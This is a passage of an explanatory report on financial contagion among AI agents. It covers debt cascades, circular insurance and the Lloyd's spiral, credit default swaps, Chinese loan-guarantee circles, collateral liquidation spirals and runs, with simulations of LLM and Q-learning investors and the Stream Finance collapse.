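Gai and Kapadia (2008), in *Contagion in Financial Networks*, model networks with arbitrary patterns of debt and find that contagion may be very unlikely yet extremely widespread when it occurs. They warn that a system's survival of large past shocks is not a reliable guide to whether it will survive the next one, because a shock of the same size might hit a part of the network where it does more harm. Their model works differently from the one by Acemoglu and colleagues, but *Financial Contagion Revisited* (2017) notes that in both, connected networks share ordinary losses well and tend to fail as a whole under large ones.

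Cascades may also have been a greater danger than the historical record suggests. Governments often step in before a cascade can run its course, as the US government did with AIG, and observers had poor data. Glasserman and Young (2015) write in their survey *Contagion in Financial Networks* that the 2007–2009 crisis exposed how little regulators and market participants knew about who owed what to whom. These points weaken the case that cascades are harmless, but they don't show that cascades are common. The bound on losses follows arithmetically from its conditions, so anyone who predicts a pure default cascade among AI agents has to say which condition fails.

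### Where agents differ from banks

Thin capital is the most likely candidate. If each agent in the first ring held only $12 of outside assets, its net worth would be $2 instead of $10. When agent 1 loses its $12, up to $9.09 of the loss can fall on other agents, but the other three have a combined net worth of only $6. All four then default, even without default costs, and pay between 86 and 94 percent of their debts. Human banks have come close to this. Glasserman and Young describe the capital of some banks before the crisis as extremely thin, even though regulators set minimum levels. An agent's owner has good reason to leave as little in its wallet as possible, since the agent can lose whatever is there.

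Small exposures help prevent contagion because an agent can survive any single default if the most it can lose to one counterparty is less than its net worth. If each agent in the original ring owed the next $10 instead of $100, agent 2 would lose $7.50 and survive, even if default destroyed half of agent 1's assets. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that increasing every debt between banks by the same factor makes the system more fragile, whatever the network's shape. A market of agents that buy data from one another for a few cents and settle immediately would be very hard to bring down this way.

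Underwriting tends to undo that advantage because it concentrates many small risks in a few insurers. Thousands of agents with trivial debts to one another may all hold guarantees from the same insurer. Glasserman and Young find spillovers most significant when institutions differ greatly in size and the one that fails has borrowed heavily, with much of its debt owed to others in the network. A large, thinly funded insurer of agents would fit that description well. Its debts would also grow just when others default, unlike the fixed debts in the Eisenberg-Noe model.

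Automatic settlement could reduce contagion or cause it. It reduces exposures by shortening the time that agents have claims on one another. But Eisenberg and Noe assume that all payments clear at the same moment, and most software settles one transaction at a time. In the ring, all four agents are solvent and none has lost anything, yet each holds $20 and owes $100. If every contract demands the full $100 in a single transfer, nobody can pay first, and all four miss the deadline. A bank in that position would ask its creditor for another hour, but a smart contract would declare a default unless its author had provided for this case.

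In 2018, Péter Csóka and P. Jean-Jacques Herings found that most processes for settling debts without a central body arrive at the worst possible clearing vector. With default costs of one half, the worst outcome for the ring is that four agents that have lost nothing each pay 16.7 percent of what they owe. It is a conjecture that markets of AI agents would behave this way, but their designers could test it in simulation before real money is involved.

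## Insurance that runs in a circle

Two insurer agents each have $40 of capital, and each sells the other $60 of cover. Each can then tell customers that it has $100 behind its promises. Together they advertise $200 of backing but have only $80 of capital. If a shock leaves each agent owing its customers $80, each claims the missing $40 from the other. The two claims cancel out, and each agent's customers get $40 of the $80 they are owed.

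Insurance is circular when one agent's ability to pay depends on a second agent's, which depends in turn on the first. Each agent's accounts look reasonable separately, since a policy from a solvent insurer is worth something. But if one agent holds $40, it is an error to count that money both as its own capital and as the other agent's insurance. This is easy to spot with two agents, but harder when the circle runs through dozens of firms that each know only the firms they deal with directly.

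The cover helps if the shock hits only one agent, because the other's $40 then makes up the rest of the $80. But neither agent could ever produce the $100 it advertised.

### The Lloyd's spiral

Insurers at Lloyd's of London built circles like this in the 1980s, mostly without meaning to. Lloyd's is a market in which groups of investors, called syndicates, take on risks. To protect themselves against catastrophes, syndicates bought excess-of-loss reinsurance, which pays for losses above a deductible. The sellers bought the same kind of reinsurance, mostly from other London insurers. As Bain explains in *Insurance Spirals and the Lloyd's Market*, claims from a single disaster therefore kept returning to firms that had just passed them on.

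Suppose that 90 percent of each claim goes to another member of the market and 10 percent goes to outsiders, who keep it. A loss of 100 leads to a second round of claims worth 90, a third worth 81, and so on:

100 + 90 + 81 + 72.9 + … = 100 / (1 − 0.9) = 1,000

Bain's general formula is X/α, where X is the original loss and α is the share that leaves the circle in each round. The real loss is still 100, and outsiders eventually bear all of it, but the members need 1,000 of reinsurance cover to pass that loss on. Gross claims from Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform that exploded in 1988, reportedly reached about ten times the insured loss.

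If no outsiders take part, the whole loss stays among the insurers. Bain repeats an example from 1992 in which insurers A and B each keep the first $1 million of any loss and buy the next $9 million of cover from the other. A disaster costs A $3 million. A keeps $1 million and claims $2 million from B. B keeps $1 million and claims the remaining $1 million from A. A has already borne its deductible for this disaster, so it claims that $1 million back from B, which claims it from A again. The claims continue until A has used up its $9 million of cover. By then A has paid $11 million in gross claims and B has paid $9 million. After subtracting what each recovered from the other, A bears $2 million of the original loss and B bears $1 million.

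A and B had agreed to keep only $2 million of losses between them, the sum of their deductibles. Bain uses that sum to measure how much risk a market can carry. Gross claims jump as soon as a loss exceeds it. A loss of exactly $2 million produces only $3 million of gross claims, but a loss of $2.01 million produces $19 million, because the extra $10,000 goes round the circle about 800 times. Bain gets a similar jump in an invented market of 200 insurers, where raising the loss from $300 million to $301 million raises gross claims from $600 million to just over $1,300 million.

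The excess falls on whoever runs out of cover first, which may not be the insurer that meant to take the most risk. The spiral also distorts prices. Insurers usually charge less for higher layers of cover because few losses reach them. In a spiral, a claim that gets past the lower layers can go straight to the top, so the upper layers should cost nearly as much as the lower ones. At Lloyd's they were far cheaper, and some underwriters thought them almost free of risk. Others understood the spiral well enough to profit from it by selling the lower layers and buying the higher ones.

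Lloyd's bore an estimated 55 percent of the Piper Alpha loss and 36 percent of the loss from Hurricane Hugo in 1989. A few years earlier, an independent estimate had put its likely share of the loss from a major US storm at about 15 percent. Bain cites an estimate that certain syndicates lost about £3.5 billion on this kind of business between 1989 and 1992. *The London Market Excess of Loss Spiral* (Bell, 2014) calls the unwinding of the spiral a key factor in the crisis at Lloyd's in the early 1990s. Bad luck also played a part. One actuary put the chance of losses worse than those of 1989 at 1 in 125.

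In *Cascading Losses in Reinsurance Networks*, Klages-Mundt and Minca (2018) argue that spirals are still a risk, although insurers have cut back on the reinsurance that reinsurers buy and many came to think of spirals as history. They simulated shocks on an estimate of the US reinsurance network and found that a firm with very precise knowledge of the network could still be very uncertain about its own losses, and that a small fraud could change losses across the whole network. They also prove that there is exactly one consistent set of claim amounts if, roughly speaking, claims shrink as they go round. The claims between A and B don't shrink, because each passes on 100 percent of its losses above its deductible.

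### When a default pays somebody

An outside disaster set off the claims at Lloyd's. The accounts become stranger when the insured event is the default of another member. In a network of ordinary debts, one agent's default can only hurt the others. A credit default swap pays its holder when somebody else defaults, so the default can make the holder richer, and the holder may then use the money to pay a third agent. The amount depends on how badly the defaulter falls short:

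payment = cover × (1 − share of its debts that the defaulter pays)

*Default Ambiguity* (Schuldenzucker, Seuken and Battiston, 2020) adds credit default swaps to the model of debts and default costs that economists use to study default cascades. It proves that a network may then have several conflicting solutions and, if default destroys any value, may have none.

Four agents are enough to produce a case with no solution:

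- A worker owes a supplier $100.
- A broker owes the worker $200.
- An insurer has sold the broker cover of $600 on the worker's default.

The worker and the broker have no other money, and the insurer has plenty. Default destroys half of a failing agent's assets.

Assuming that the worker pays in full leads to a contradiction, and so does assuming that it defaults. If it pays in full, the insurer owes nothing, so the broker has nothing to give the worker, and the worker cannot pay. If it defaults, it must have less than $100, and it loses half of that, so it pays the supplier less than $50. More than half its debt is then unpaid, so the insurer owes the broker more than $300. The broker can therefore pay the worker its $200, which is enough to pay the supplier, so the worker does not default.

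Through the broker, the worker effectively holds insurance against its own default. Nobody has to plan this, and neither agent would notice anything odd in its own accounts. Schuldenzucker and colleagues suggest that the broker might have borrowed from the worker and later bet on the worker's default, before a shock wiped out both.

If default destroyed nothing, the worker would pay $85.71, the insurer would pay the broker the same amount, and the broker would pass it on. Schuldenzucker and colleagues prove that a solution always exists when default costs are zero, but it may not be one that everybody can accept. Suppose two agents each owe $100 to outsiders, have no money, and hold $200 of cover against the other's default. In one solution, the first agent pays nothing, and the second collects $200, pays its debt and keeps $100. In another, the roles are reversed. In a third, both agents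 default and pay two thirds of their debts. None of these is best for both agents, whereas a network of debts without insurance always has a solution that is best for everyone. Each agent therefore has a reason to get the other declared in default first.

### What settlement software would do

A program that recalculated the four agents' payments until they stopped changing would never finish, because its results would keep alternating between the worker being able to pay and being unable to pay.

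Software is more likely to settle contracts one at a time, and the result then depends on the order. Schuldenzucker and colleagues work through both orders for this network, assuming the software closes a debt once it records a default.

| Debt the software settles first | Supplier gets | Worker ends with | Broker ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker's debt to the supplier | $0 | $200 | $400 |
| Broker's debt to the worker | $0 | $0 | $600 |

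The insurer pays out $600 in both cases, six times what the supplier was owed, and the supplier gets none of it. The broker is $200 better off if its own debt comes up first. On a public blockchain, whoever assembles a block of transactions chooses their order. Traders already pay for favourable positions, so the broker could probably pay to have its debt come up first.

To get around this, Tathagata Banerjee and Zachary Feinstein proposed in 2018 that a swap pay one round after the default that triggers it. A solution then always exists. But a creditor who needs the money immediately may go bankrupt before it arrives, so the swap no longer insures the debt completely.

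When people cannot disentangle claims, they sometimes stop settling them. Insurers in the London spiral had treated the losses of Kuwait Airways and British Airways aircraft in Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait as one event. In 2003 an English court held that they were two. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, insurers could not separate the valid claims from those they had wrongly combined or should never have paid. The market stopped settling claims, which halted the spiral. A smart contract would have kept passing the wrong claims from insurer to insurer unless its author had given someone the power to pause it.

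### Which networks are safe

Schuldenzucker and colleagues trace the trouble to what traders call naked cover, which insures holders for more than the defaulter owes them. The broker's cover is naked because the worker owes the broker nothing.

In the table below, a loop is a chain of dependence that leads back to where it began, and a short position is one that gains from another member's trouble.

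| Network | Does a solution always exist? | Is one solution always best for everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Debts only | Yes | Yes |
| Debts and swaps on outsiders only | Yes | Yes |
| Swaps on members, none of them naked | Yes | Yes |
| Naked swaps, no loops | Yes, exactly one | Yes |
| Naked swaps, loops without short positions | Yes | No |
| Naked swaps, loops with short positions | Only if default costs are zero | No |

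These results are theorems that hold whatever happens to the members' outside assets. The four agents belong in the last row. Sending every contract through a well-funded central party does not help networks in that row, because members can still gain from one another's defaults even if the central party never fails.

An ordinary guarantee is not naked, because the creditor who holds it stands to lose the money. The same is true for a user whose agent has cover under Insured Agents. But if users could sell their policies as tokens, a buyer with no money at stake would hold naked cover, and the market could end up in the last row of the table even if the original contracts didn't change.

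Even if a solution exists, finding it may take too long. *The Computational Complexity of Financial Networks with Credit Default Swaps* (Schuldenzucker, Seuken and Battiston, 2017) shows that swaps and debts can imitate a logic circuit, in which a bank that pays nearly everything stands for 1 and a bank that pays little stands for 0. Working out who pays what can therefore be as hard as solving an arbitrary logic puzzle. Deciding whether a solution exists is NP-complete, and finding an approximate one when default costs are zero is PPAD-complete. No known method solves either problem quickly in every case.

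*Approximate clearing in financial networks with credit default swaps* (Čertík, 2026) proves that the problem can stay hard even if a rough answer is acceptable, with each bank's payment rate up to 25 percentage points away from what its assets imply. If the allowed error is above about 28 points, a fast method exists. These results concern the worst possible networks, and real ones may be much easier. Without naked swaps, a simple procedure quickly gets as close to a solution as needed.

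### China's guarantee circles

Many small Chinese firms guaranteed one another's loans, forming circles. Banks liked to lend against collateral, so a firm with none needed another company to guarantee its loan. According to *Risk Contagion along Loan Guarantee Chain* (2018), guarantors typically received about 4 percent of the loan and did not have to count the guarantee as debt. Exchanging guarantees cut the firms' borrowing costs, as *Prediction defaults for networked-guarantee loans* (2017) points out, and helped them grow. But when two firms guarantee each other, the bank gets a second signature on each loan without any extra money behind either.

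Exports had fallen during the global financial crisis, and by 2011 borrowers were defaulting. Tianyu Construction, a property developer in Hangzhou, collapsed late that year. Caixin's *Domino Risk Grips Zhejiang Bankers, Borrowers* (2012) reported that the collapse affected 62 companies in a network of mutual guarantees, with about 6 billion yuan of loans at stake. In nearby Wenzhou, 28 such networks covered 50.7 billion yuan, equal to 11.8 percent of the city's annual output.

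Some of the guarantors that failed had been substantial businesses. ZhongCheng Construction Group, one of China's top 500 private companies, had to pay 63 million yuan after the head of a company it had guaranteed fled to the United States in 2011. It had guaranteed at least 300 million yuan of debt in all, and it filed for bankruptcy in 2015 because it could pay neither that nor its own debts. Jianjie Chemical Fiber, a yarn producer, went into liquidation after another textile firm defaulted on debts that Jianjie had guaranteed. China Daily (2014) reported that Jianjie's collapse hit five more textile firms and put 3 billion yuan ($480 million) of loans at risk. Several years later, at least 28 private companies in the city of Dongying were trying to restructure their debts, mainly because of loans they had guaranteed, according to Asian Legal Business.

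*Risk Contagion along Loan Guarantee Chain* finds milder effects among listed companies than in the worst cases, which newspapers tend to report. Among 57,246 guaranteed loans between 2004 and 2016, it counts 405 lawsuits by banks against guarantors. The guarantors' shares did 2.3 percent worse than expected over the 11 days around the announcement of a lawsuit, and their risk of financial distress rose that year but then faded. Banks often lent the guarantors more money afterwards, which helped them recover. But listed companies tend to be stronger than the small firms in the circles, and an automated lender might not lend more to a guarantor in trouble.

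*Default contagion and systemic risk in loan guarantee networks* (2019) stress-tested a network built from data on Zhejiang, the province that includes Hangzhou and Wenzhou. Most firms had few links, but a few had very many. The network withstood the failure of single companies, but more widespread shocks easily overwhelmed it.

The shape of the links also mattered. *Network Subgraphs of the heterogeneous Chinese credit system* (2018) compared 15 small patterns of guarantees and found that the best two were a single link and a "2-star", in which two links meet at one firm. Neither forms a circle of three. Part of the reason may be that the guarantors in 2-stars tended to be large firms, while small firms were more likely to rely on mutual guarantees.

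### What a master insurer adds

In the layered version of Insured Agents, specialist insurers certify an agent and a master insurer above them posts the final bond. Whether the master makes users safer depends on where its money comes from. An analyst can check this by cancelling every claim that one member of the group has on another and adding up what remains.

Suppose two specialists have $40 each and the master has $50 from outside investors, so the group has $130. If the master had instead borrowed its $50 from the specialists, the group would have only $80, however many layers there were. The master's bond would still look genuine in a public registry, because the tokens would be there. The specialists would have less money to pay their own claims, but each might still list its loan to the master as an asset.

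The master may also bring in $50 of its own and then buy $50 of cover from the specialists. The group still has $130, but the master can now advertise $100. If its policy covers only the specialists' customers, a large claim may reach the master after the specialists have spent their money on it, when the cover the master bought from them is worth least.

The specialists' certificates can even reduce the total capital posted. If they lead the master to post $30 instead of $50 and the specialists post nothing extra, $20 less is available to cover users' losses. That may be reasonable if the specialists' checks prevent losses, but users are then relying on the specialists' judgment instead of that $20.

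Hua and colleagues' reserve avoids the circle because policies from other agents don't count towards it. The agent's provider could still have borrowed the money in the reserve, but the lender would bear that risk instead of the user.

### When mutual guarantees work

Circular cover can greatly increase customers' protection if the members' losses are independent. Suppose each of the two agents with $40 has a 2 percent chance of an $80 loss in a given month. Without the other's cover, an agent that suffers the loss pays its customers $40. With it, the customers get the full $80 unless both agents are hit in the same month, when they get $40. If the losses are independent, that happens in only 2 percent of the months when the first agent is hit, and its customers receive an average of $79.20. The cover nearly doubles customers' protection without the agents raising any money. If half of one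 agent's losses coincide with the other's, the average falls to $60. If all of them do, it is $40, the same as without the cover.

Bain makes the same point with storms. When European and Japanese reinsurers swap storm risks, both sides are safer, because a storm in Europe doesn't make one in Japan more likely. If the Japanese reinsurers then pass some of the European risk back to Europe, the Europeans are again exposed to the risk they thought they had sold. Two guarantor agents that run on the same model, or keep their reserves in the same token, are in a similar position to two European reinsurers swapping European storm risks.

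Independence is not enough if the promises are too large. In the Lloyd's example, A and B could have shared any single loss of up to $2 million without trouble. Bain shows that mutual reinsurance need not cause unintended losses even above that level, if outsiders are willing to take the excess and the members buy enough cover for it to reach them. Shipowners' mutual insurance clubs can raise more money after a bad year by asking members for extra contributions. Two agents whose owners don't intend to put in any more money have neither outside cover nor extra contributions to draw on.

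Somebody also has to see the whole network. In *Systemic Risk Management in Financial Networks with Credit Default Swaps*, Leduc, Poledna and Thurner argue that banks could make their lending network more resilient by selling one another default swaps. In their model, a regulator who knows the pattern of loans steers the swaps to move exposures to banks better placed to bear them. Agents that choose insurers by price would have no such regulator to guide them, and the cheapest cover might well come from an agent that already relies on them.

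## Collateral calls, forced sales and runs

An agent that owns more than it owes can still default if its debts are due today and most of its assets will not pay out until next month. Such an agent is illiquid, whereas an insolvent agent owes more than it owns. Illiquidity can lead to insolvency, because an agent that needs cash immediately may have to sell assets for less than they are worth. Those sales can also lower the price for everyone else who holds the same assets.

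### How one forced sale causes the next

Blockchain lending protocols usually require a borrower to pledge tokens worth more than the loan. The loan-to-value ratio is the debt divided by the value of those tokens. If the ratio reaches a set limit, the protocol allows the tokens to be sold immediately without asking the borrower.

Suppose agent A borrows $70 against 100 tokens worth $1 each, and the loan terms force a sale when the loan reaches 80 percent of the tokens' value. This happens when the tokens are worth $70/0.8, or $87.50 in total, so a 12.5 percent fall in the price triggers the sale. The tokens are then still worth $17.50 more than the loan.

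Agent B has also pledged 100 tokens but owes only $68, so its price limit is 85 cents. If each sale of 100 tokens lowers the price by 5 cents, the following happens.

1. Bad news lowers the price from $1 to 87.5 cents. A reaches its limit, but B does not.
2. The protocol sells 82 of A's tokens to repay the $70, and the price falls to 83.4 cents.
3. B is now past its limit. The protocol sells 84 of its tokens, and the price falls to 79.2 cents.
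4. Any other agent that owes more than about $63 against 100 tokens is now past its limit too.

The news lowered the price by 12.5 percent, and the two sales brought the total fall to 21 percent. Both lenders got their money back. A lender loses money only if the price falls so far before the sale that the proceeds don't cover the debt. If the price had dropped straight to 60 cents, A's tokens would have raised less than $60 towards a $70 debt.

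The spiral goes further when more borrowers are close to their limits and fewer buyers are waiting. Borrowers can end up close to their limits for trivial reasons. In Li's lending experiment, the order of a menu changed how many agents were heavily in debt. *The Decentralized Financial Crisis* (2020) stress-tested a simplified lending protocol with random simulations and found that, under plausible conditions, a lack of buyers could leave the protocol with less collateral than debt. Borrowers would then have good reason to default, and the paper predicts that the losses would spread to other protocols that accept the same token.

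Some borrowers increase the danger by using each loan to buy more tokens, which they pledge for another loan. At 70 cents of debt per dollar of tokens, an agent that starts with $100 can build up $333 of tokens and $233 of debt. A 12.5 percent fall in the token price still triggers the sale, but this agent loses $42 of its $100, and the protocol has to recover more than three times as much debt as it did from A. *Institutionalizing risk curation in decentralized credit* (2025) describes how this recursive borrowing raises returns in calm markets and speeds up liquidation under stress.

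Forced sales can be very large. Omelchenko's *How Stream Finance's Collapse Exposed DeFi's Looping Yield Bubble* reports that liquidations wiped out about $20 billion in cryptocurrency markets on 10 October 2025. Ether (ETH) fell 21 percent in the crash, but these figures don't show how much of the fall the forced sales caused.

An underwriter can be caught in the same spiral. A $1,000 stake held in ether would have fallen to $790 in that crash, while agents that had borrowed against ether were losing their collateral. If the rules required the underwriter to restore its stake, it would have had to raise $210 in cash, perhaps by selling tokens itself. AIG was in a similar position when it faced collateral calls in 2008, although it could dispute the calls with the people making them.

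### Why members leave a sound pool

Suppose ten agents each put $100 into a pool that guarantees their debts, and each can take its $100 back at any time. The pool keeps $300 in cash and lends out $700. The loans will bring in $770 next month but would sell today for only half their face value. If no claims arrive, the members who stay share whatever is left.

| Members who leave today | What each remaining member gets next month |
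|---|---|
| None | $107 |
| 3 | $110 |
| 4 | $92 |
| 5 | $66 |
| 6 | $27.50 |
| 7 or more | Nothing |

A member that expects at most three others to leave should stay, because it will get more than $100. A member that expects four or more others to leave should leave immediately. If all ten try to leave, the pool can raise only $650, so six get their $100 back, one gets $50 and three get nothing. This can happen even though the loans are sound and every member would have made a profit if all ten had stayed.

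Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig set out this logic for banks in 1983. In their model, a bank has two stable outcomes, one where all depositors stay and one where all run, because each depositor's best choice depends on what the others do. Rajan and Ruaño point out in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) that the model cannot predict which outcome will occur.

Members of a pool that guarantees debts have a further reason to leave, because those who stay must take on the guarantees that departing members helped back. The earlier $7,000 pool, for example, covers a hundred traders for $1,000 each. If members withdraw half the money and the guarantees remain, the pool can pay three claims in full instead of seven. Even if the traders fail independently, its chance of running short in a given month rises from less than 0.1 percent to about 14 percent. A locked stake, like the one in Insured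 Agents, avoids this problem because the insurer cannot withdraw it.

### Language models as depositors

Rajan and Ruaño simulated how bank runs accelerate, using a language model, gpt-4.1-mini, to play each bank's 50 depositors. In each round, a depositor saw the bank's finances, the share of depositors who had just withdrawn, and posts from its neighbours on a social network. It then chose whether to withdraw and could write a post. The bank paid out its cash first and then sold long-term assets at a discount of 10 to 15 percent. Withdrawals raised the risk of default that depositors saw in the next round.

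Rajan and Ruaño compared the model with volunteers in a laboratory experiment to check whether it behaved like people. The volunteers chose between a fragile bank with a higher return and a safer bank with a lower one, then decided whether to withdraw early. As the fragile bank became more vulnerable, the model moved towards the safer one, and it withdrew early mainly at the highest of three levels of vulnerability. The volunteers' choices followed the same broad pattern but were more varied. The comparison covers only first-round choices in one experiment, and they give no numerical measure of the fit, so it supports the direction of the model's responses but not their size.

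The main simulation had three banks, based on Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), First Republic and a safer regional bank during the US bank runs of March 2023. SVB failed after depositors withdrew 30 percent of its deposits, and First Republic failed after they withdrew 40 percent. The regional bank lost 6 percent and survived. The real banks got into trouble in the same order, but the figures come from running the simulation once, and its design made that order more likely. A script raised SVB's risk of default, regulators would seize SVB at a lower level of withdrawals than the other two banks, and only a fifth as much alarm reached the regional bank as reached First Republic.

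A larger set of 4,900 runs tested how trouble spreads from SVB to First Republic. First Republic failed in 20 percent of runs when the banks were linked only by depositors with accounts at both, in 5 percent when they were linked only by the social network, and in 65 percent when they were linked by both. Each figure comes from only 20 runs, but a jump to 65 percent is unlikely to be due to chance. Two weak links between banks, or between pools of agents, might therefore be dangerous together.

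Rajan and Ruaño also report a tipping point in the rate at which alarm about SVB spills over to First Republic. They say that First Republic usually survives when the rate is below about 0.10 and usually fails when it is above. Their own results don't fit this well. With the shared depositors and the social network in place, First Republic failed in 65 percent of simulations at a rate of zero and in 35 to 55 percent at 0.15. Their comparison with theory also contains a mistake. Under the rule they use, depositors withdraw if their estimate of the bank's strength is below 0.251. Rajan and Ruaño put SVB's strength at 0.93 and conclude that more than 99 percent would withdraw, but the rule implies that almost nobody would.

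The study is better evidence about networks than about AI agents. The printed prompt includes an instruction that depositors are more likely to withdraw if many neighbours are worried or many people withdrew in the last round, so Rajan and Ruaño partly assumed that panic would spread. They also got similar results when they replaced the language model with a simple formula.

### Two kinds of AI investor

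In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper from May 2026, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues studied AI agents as investors in their own right. The paper gives the researchers' views, not the ECB's.

In their simulation, 50 investors each own one share of a fund, and 30 of them can leave today. Anyone who leaves gets $1, but the fund has to sell $1.25 of assets to pay it. If W investors leave, each one who stays gets

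2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

where θ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the fund's investments. At a strength of 0.6, staying pays $1.20 if nobody leaves, $1 if 20 leave and 79 cents if 29 leave. Below 0.5, leaving is always better. Above about 0.77, staying is better even if all the others go. Between those levels, the best choice depends on the others, as it does in the ten-member pool.

Some of the investors used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. A Q-learning agent keeps an estimate of the reward from each action, usually picks the action with the higher estimate and occasionally tries the other. After 500,000 practice rounds, these agents left if the fund's strength was below about 0.56 and stayed if it was above. This is the best strategy for an agent that expects each of the others to be equally likely to leave or stay.

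Anand and colleagues then added a risk of default. With probability θ, the fund now paid as if its strength were 1, and otherwise it paid nothing. The average payout was unchanged, but the Q-learning agents kept leaving up to a strength of about 0.85. At 0.8, they would have done better on average by staying, since an investor who stays can expect $1.60 if nobody leaves and about $1.05 even if the other 29 all do.

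The cause is the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too. Each default lowers an agent's estimate of what staying pays. Once the estimate drops below $1, the agent rarely stays again, so it has little chance to discover that staying usually pays more. The ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary of the research by the same researchers, contrasts this "lose-lose" result with collusion, in which learning algorithms settle on an outcome that benefits them all.

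The size of the effect depends on the setup. When a default still returned 75 cents, the agents stopped leaving in cases where staying was always the better choice. Slower learning delayed the rush. But when all 50 investors could leave and the fund could run out of cash, the agents kept leaving up to a strength of 0.95. A guarantee pool that earns steady premiums and occasionally suffers a very large loss looks more like the version with default risk, so agents trained this way might be quick to abandon it, though nobody has tested that.

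The other investors were language models, each a separate call to DeepSeek's R1. They all left weak funds and stayed in strong ones, and default risk hardly changed their decisions. At intermediate strengths they split, even though they had identical instructions. In their written reasoning, some expected the other investors to stay because that was best for everyone, while others assumed the rest would choose at random or planned for the worst case. They agreed on the arithmetic, and at a strength of 0.55 their average estimate of the number of departures that would make staying a loss was 13.6, close to the correct 13.3.

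The language models became more predictable when each received a slightly different private estimate of the fund's strength. They all reasoned the same way, leaving if their estimate was below a threshold. In one test, where the fund's strength was 0.55, 16 models left and 14 stayed because their estimates differed.

This evidence suggests that language-model agents are less likely than Q-learning agents to flee a sound fund, but that it is harder to predict how many will leave a fund of middling strength. It comes from one language model, and each agent decided once without seeing what the others did. Agents that share a public ledger could watch one another leave, as Rajan and Ruaño's depositors did.

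### Stream Finance and Elixir

In November 2025, a run brought down two decentralised finance (DeFi) companies that held each other's tokens. DeFi uses smart contracts to provide services such as lending. People made the important decisions, so the case is a precedent for AI agents rather than an example of them.

Stream Finance gave depositors a dollar token called xUSD and advertised a yield of 18 percent, while the large lending protocol Aave was paying 4.8 percent. Elixir issued another dollar token, deUSD. On 28 October, Schlag, the pseudonymous lead of the DeFi project Yearn, reported that Stream and Elixir were minting each other's tokens in a loop and had turned $1.9 million into about 14.5 million xUSD. Omelchenko recounts that Elixir was also lending to Stream in a private market where Stream was the only borrower and used its own xUSD as collateral.

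Stream had meanwhile entrusted money to an outside manager. DL News' *Stream Finance founders sue business partner* reports the founders' allegation that this manager faced a margin call, a demand for more collateral, on a personal loan during the crash of 10 October. They say he lost his position and used Stream's assets to cover the loss. Stream lost about $93 million, nearly everything he controlled and about 17 percent of the assets entrusted to it. If the allegation is true, a margin call on a loan unknown to Stream's customers led to the collapse.

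On 3 November, hackers took $128 million from Balancer, another DeFi protocol, and users began withdrawing from anything that looked connected, including Stream. Stream announced its loss the next day and froze withdrawals. Within a day, xUSD fell from $1.26 to as little as 16 cents.

Elixir (2025) said that Stream held about 90 percent of all deUSD, worth some $75 million, and that a similar share of deUSD's remaining backing was a loan to Stream. If those two claims cancel out, about a tenth of the backing is left to cover the remaining tenth of the tokens. That may be why Elixir promised the other holders a dollar per token and acted to stop Stream from cashing in its deUSD before repaying the loan. Elixir said it had already paid 80 percent of the holders other than Stream.

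Stream's failure froze about $160 million of deposits and left an estimated $285 million owed to lenders, according to The Defiant's *Stream Finance Starts Collecting Creditor Claims in Step Toward 'Global Resolution'*. Several lending protocols had accepted xUSD as collateral, and the effects on individual lenders varied. One vault wrote off 3.6 percent, according to Threshold Network's *Elixir deUSD Morpho Vault Incident Postmortem November 2025* (2025).

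Protos' *Four months on, MEV Capital falls victim to $4B DeFi daisy chain* reports that the total held in similar yield vaults fell by almost half over the following month, from $10 billion. That drop includes withdrawals as well as losses, so it overstates the damage. Projects that had stayed out of the lending loops were unharmed.

Stream was unsound before the panic. Schlag suspected before the run that the linked tokens had less than 10 cents of real backing per dollar. A smaller case in 2026 is closer to Diamond and Dybvig's model, in which panic can destroy a sound pool. After a token called msUSD collapsed, customers withdrew $8.5 million from a vault run by Altura, although the company said it had never been exposed to msUSD. Altura had put some of the money into investments it could not sell quickly, so it paused withdrawals and closed the vault, according to Protos' *Main Street’s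 msUSD collapses as Altura winds down vault*. But Altura was offering a yield of almost 30 percent, and the only evidence that the vault was sound is the company's own word.

### Whether machine speed makes it worse

Runs are already fast. SVB's customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Withdrawals on a blockchain can be even faster. In November 2026, borrowers had borrowed all the cash in a lending pool run by Sky, a stablecoin project, so depositors could not withdraw their money. When Sky's founder repaid $3 million of his own debt to the pool, users withdrew that money in 24 seconds, according to *USDS stakers drain Sky liquidity pool in 24 seconds* (Wise, 2026).

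Speed does not change how much a pool can raise by selling its assets today, so the ten-member pool can pay out $650 whether its members leave over a day or within a second. Owners still have reason to buy faster agents, because being faster than the others helps a member get paid.

A fast run is dangerous because it leaves no time for more cash to arrive. If the ten members took a month to leave, the loans would fall due and the pool could pay everyone in full, but if they leave within an hour, the pool has to sell its loans at half price. AI agents can speed up withdrawals without making borrowers repay any sooner. Anyone who might lend the pool money to get through the month also needs time to check that the pool is sound.

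Speed can help borrowers who need only a little cash. After the protocol sold A's tokens, B could have stayed within its limit by repaying about $1.30, which would have prevented the sale of another 84 tokens. An AI agent with the cash available could make that payment in seconds, even when a human borrower would probably be asleep. But if hundreds of agents keep their spare cash in the same pool and withdraw it at once to protect their collateral, they could stop the price spiral but start a run on the pool.

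Lending pools can also change their prices quickly, and many automatically raise the interest rate when cash runs short to encourage borrowers to repay. *Sky founder’s debt leaves $160M stUSDS deposits trapped* (Harrison, 2026) reports that Sky's rate rose from 5 to 25 percent in about a month, yet about $160 million of deposits remained trapped. Sky's founder reportedly owed about half of the loans. On a debt of $80 million, the increase would add about $44,000 a day in interest, which was not enough to make him repay in full. The case is unusual because one borrower owed so much and the protocol had paused forced sales, but a higher rate cannot make any borrower repay without the cash to do so.

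A pool could instead charge members for leaving. If the ten-member pool paid each leaver only $65, a member's share of the proceeds if the pool sold all its assets, members would always get more by staying. But agents that expected the charge would have reason to leave before it was introduced, and the better they were at predicting it, the earlier the run would start.

Anand and colleagues cite theoretical work by Danielsson and Uthemann in which AI's speed, among other features, makes the change from calm to crisis more abrupt. Neither simulation tests the effect of speed, because the investors in *Ex Machina* make a single decision, and Rajan and Ruaño limit withdrawals to 10 percent of a bank's deposits per round. It is therefore still a conjecture that faster agents would make runs worse. The conjecture is most convincing for a pool that promises instant withdrawals and holds assets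 it cannot sell quickly.

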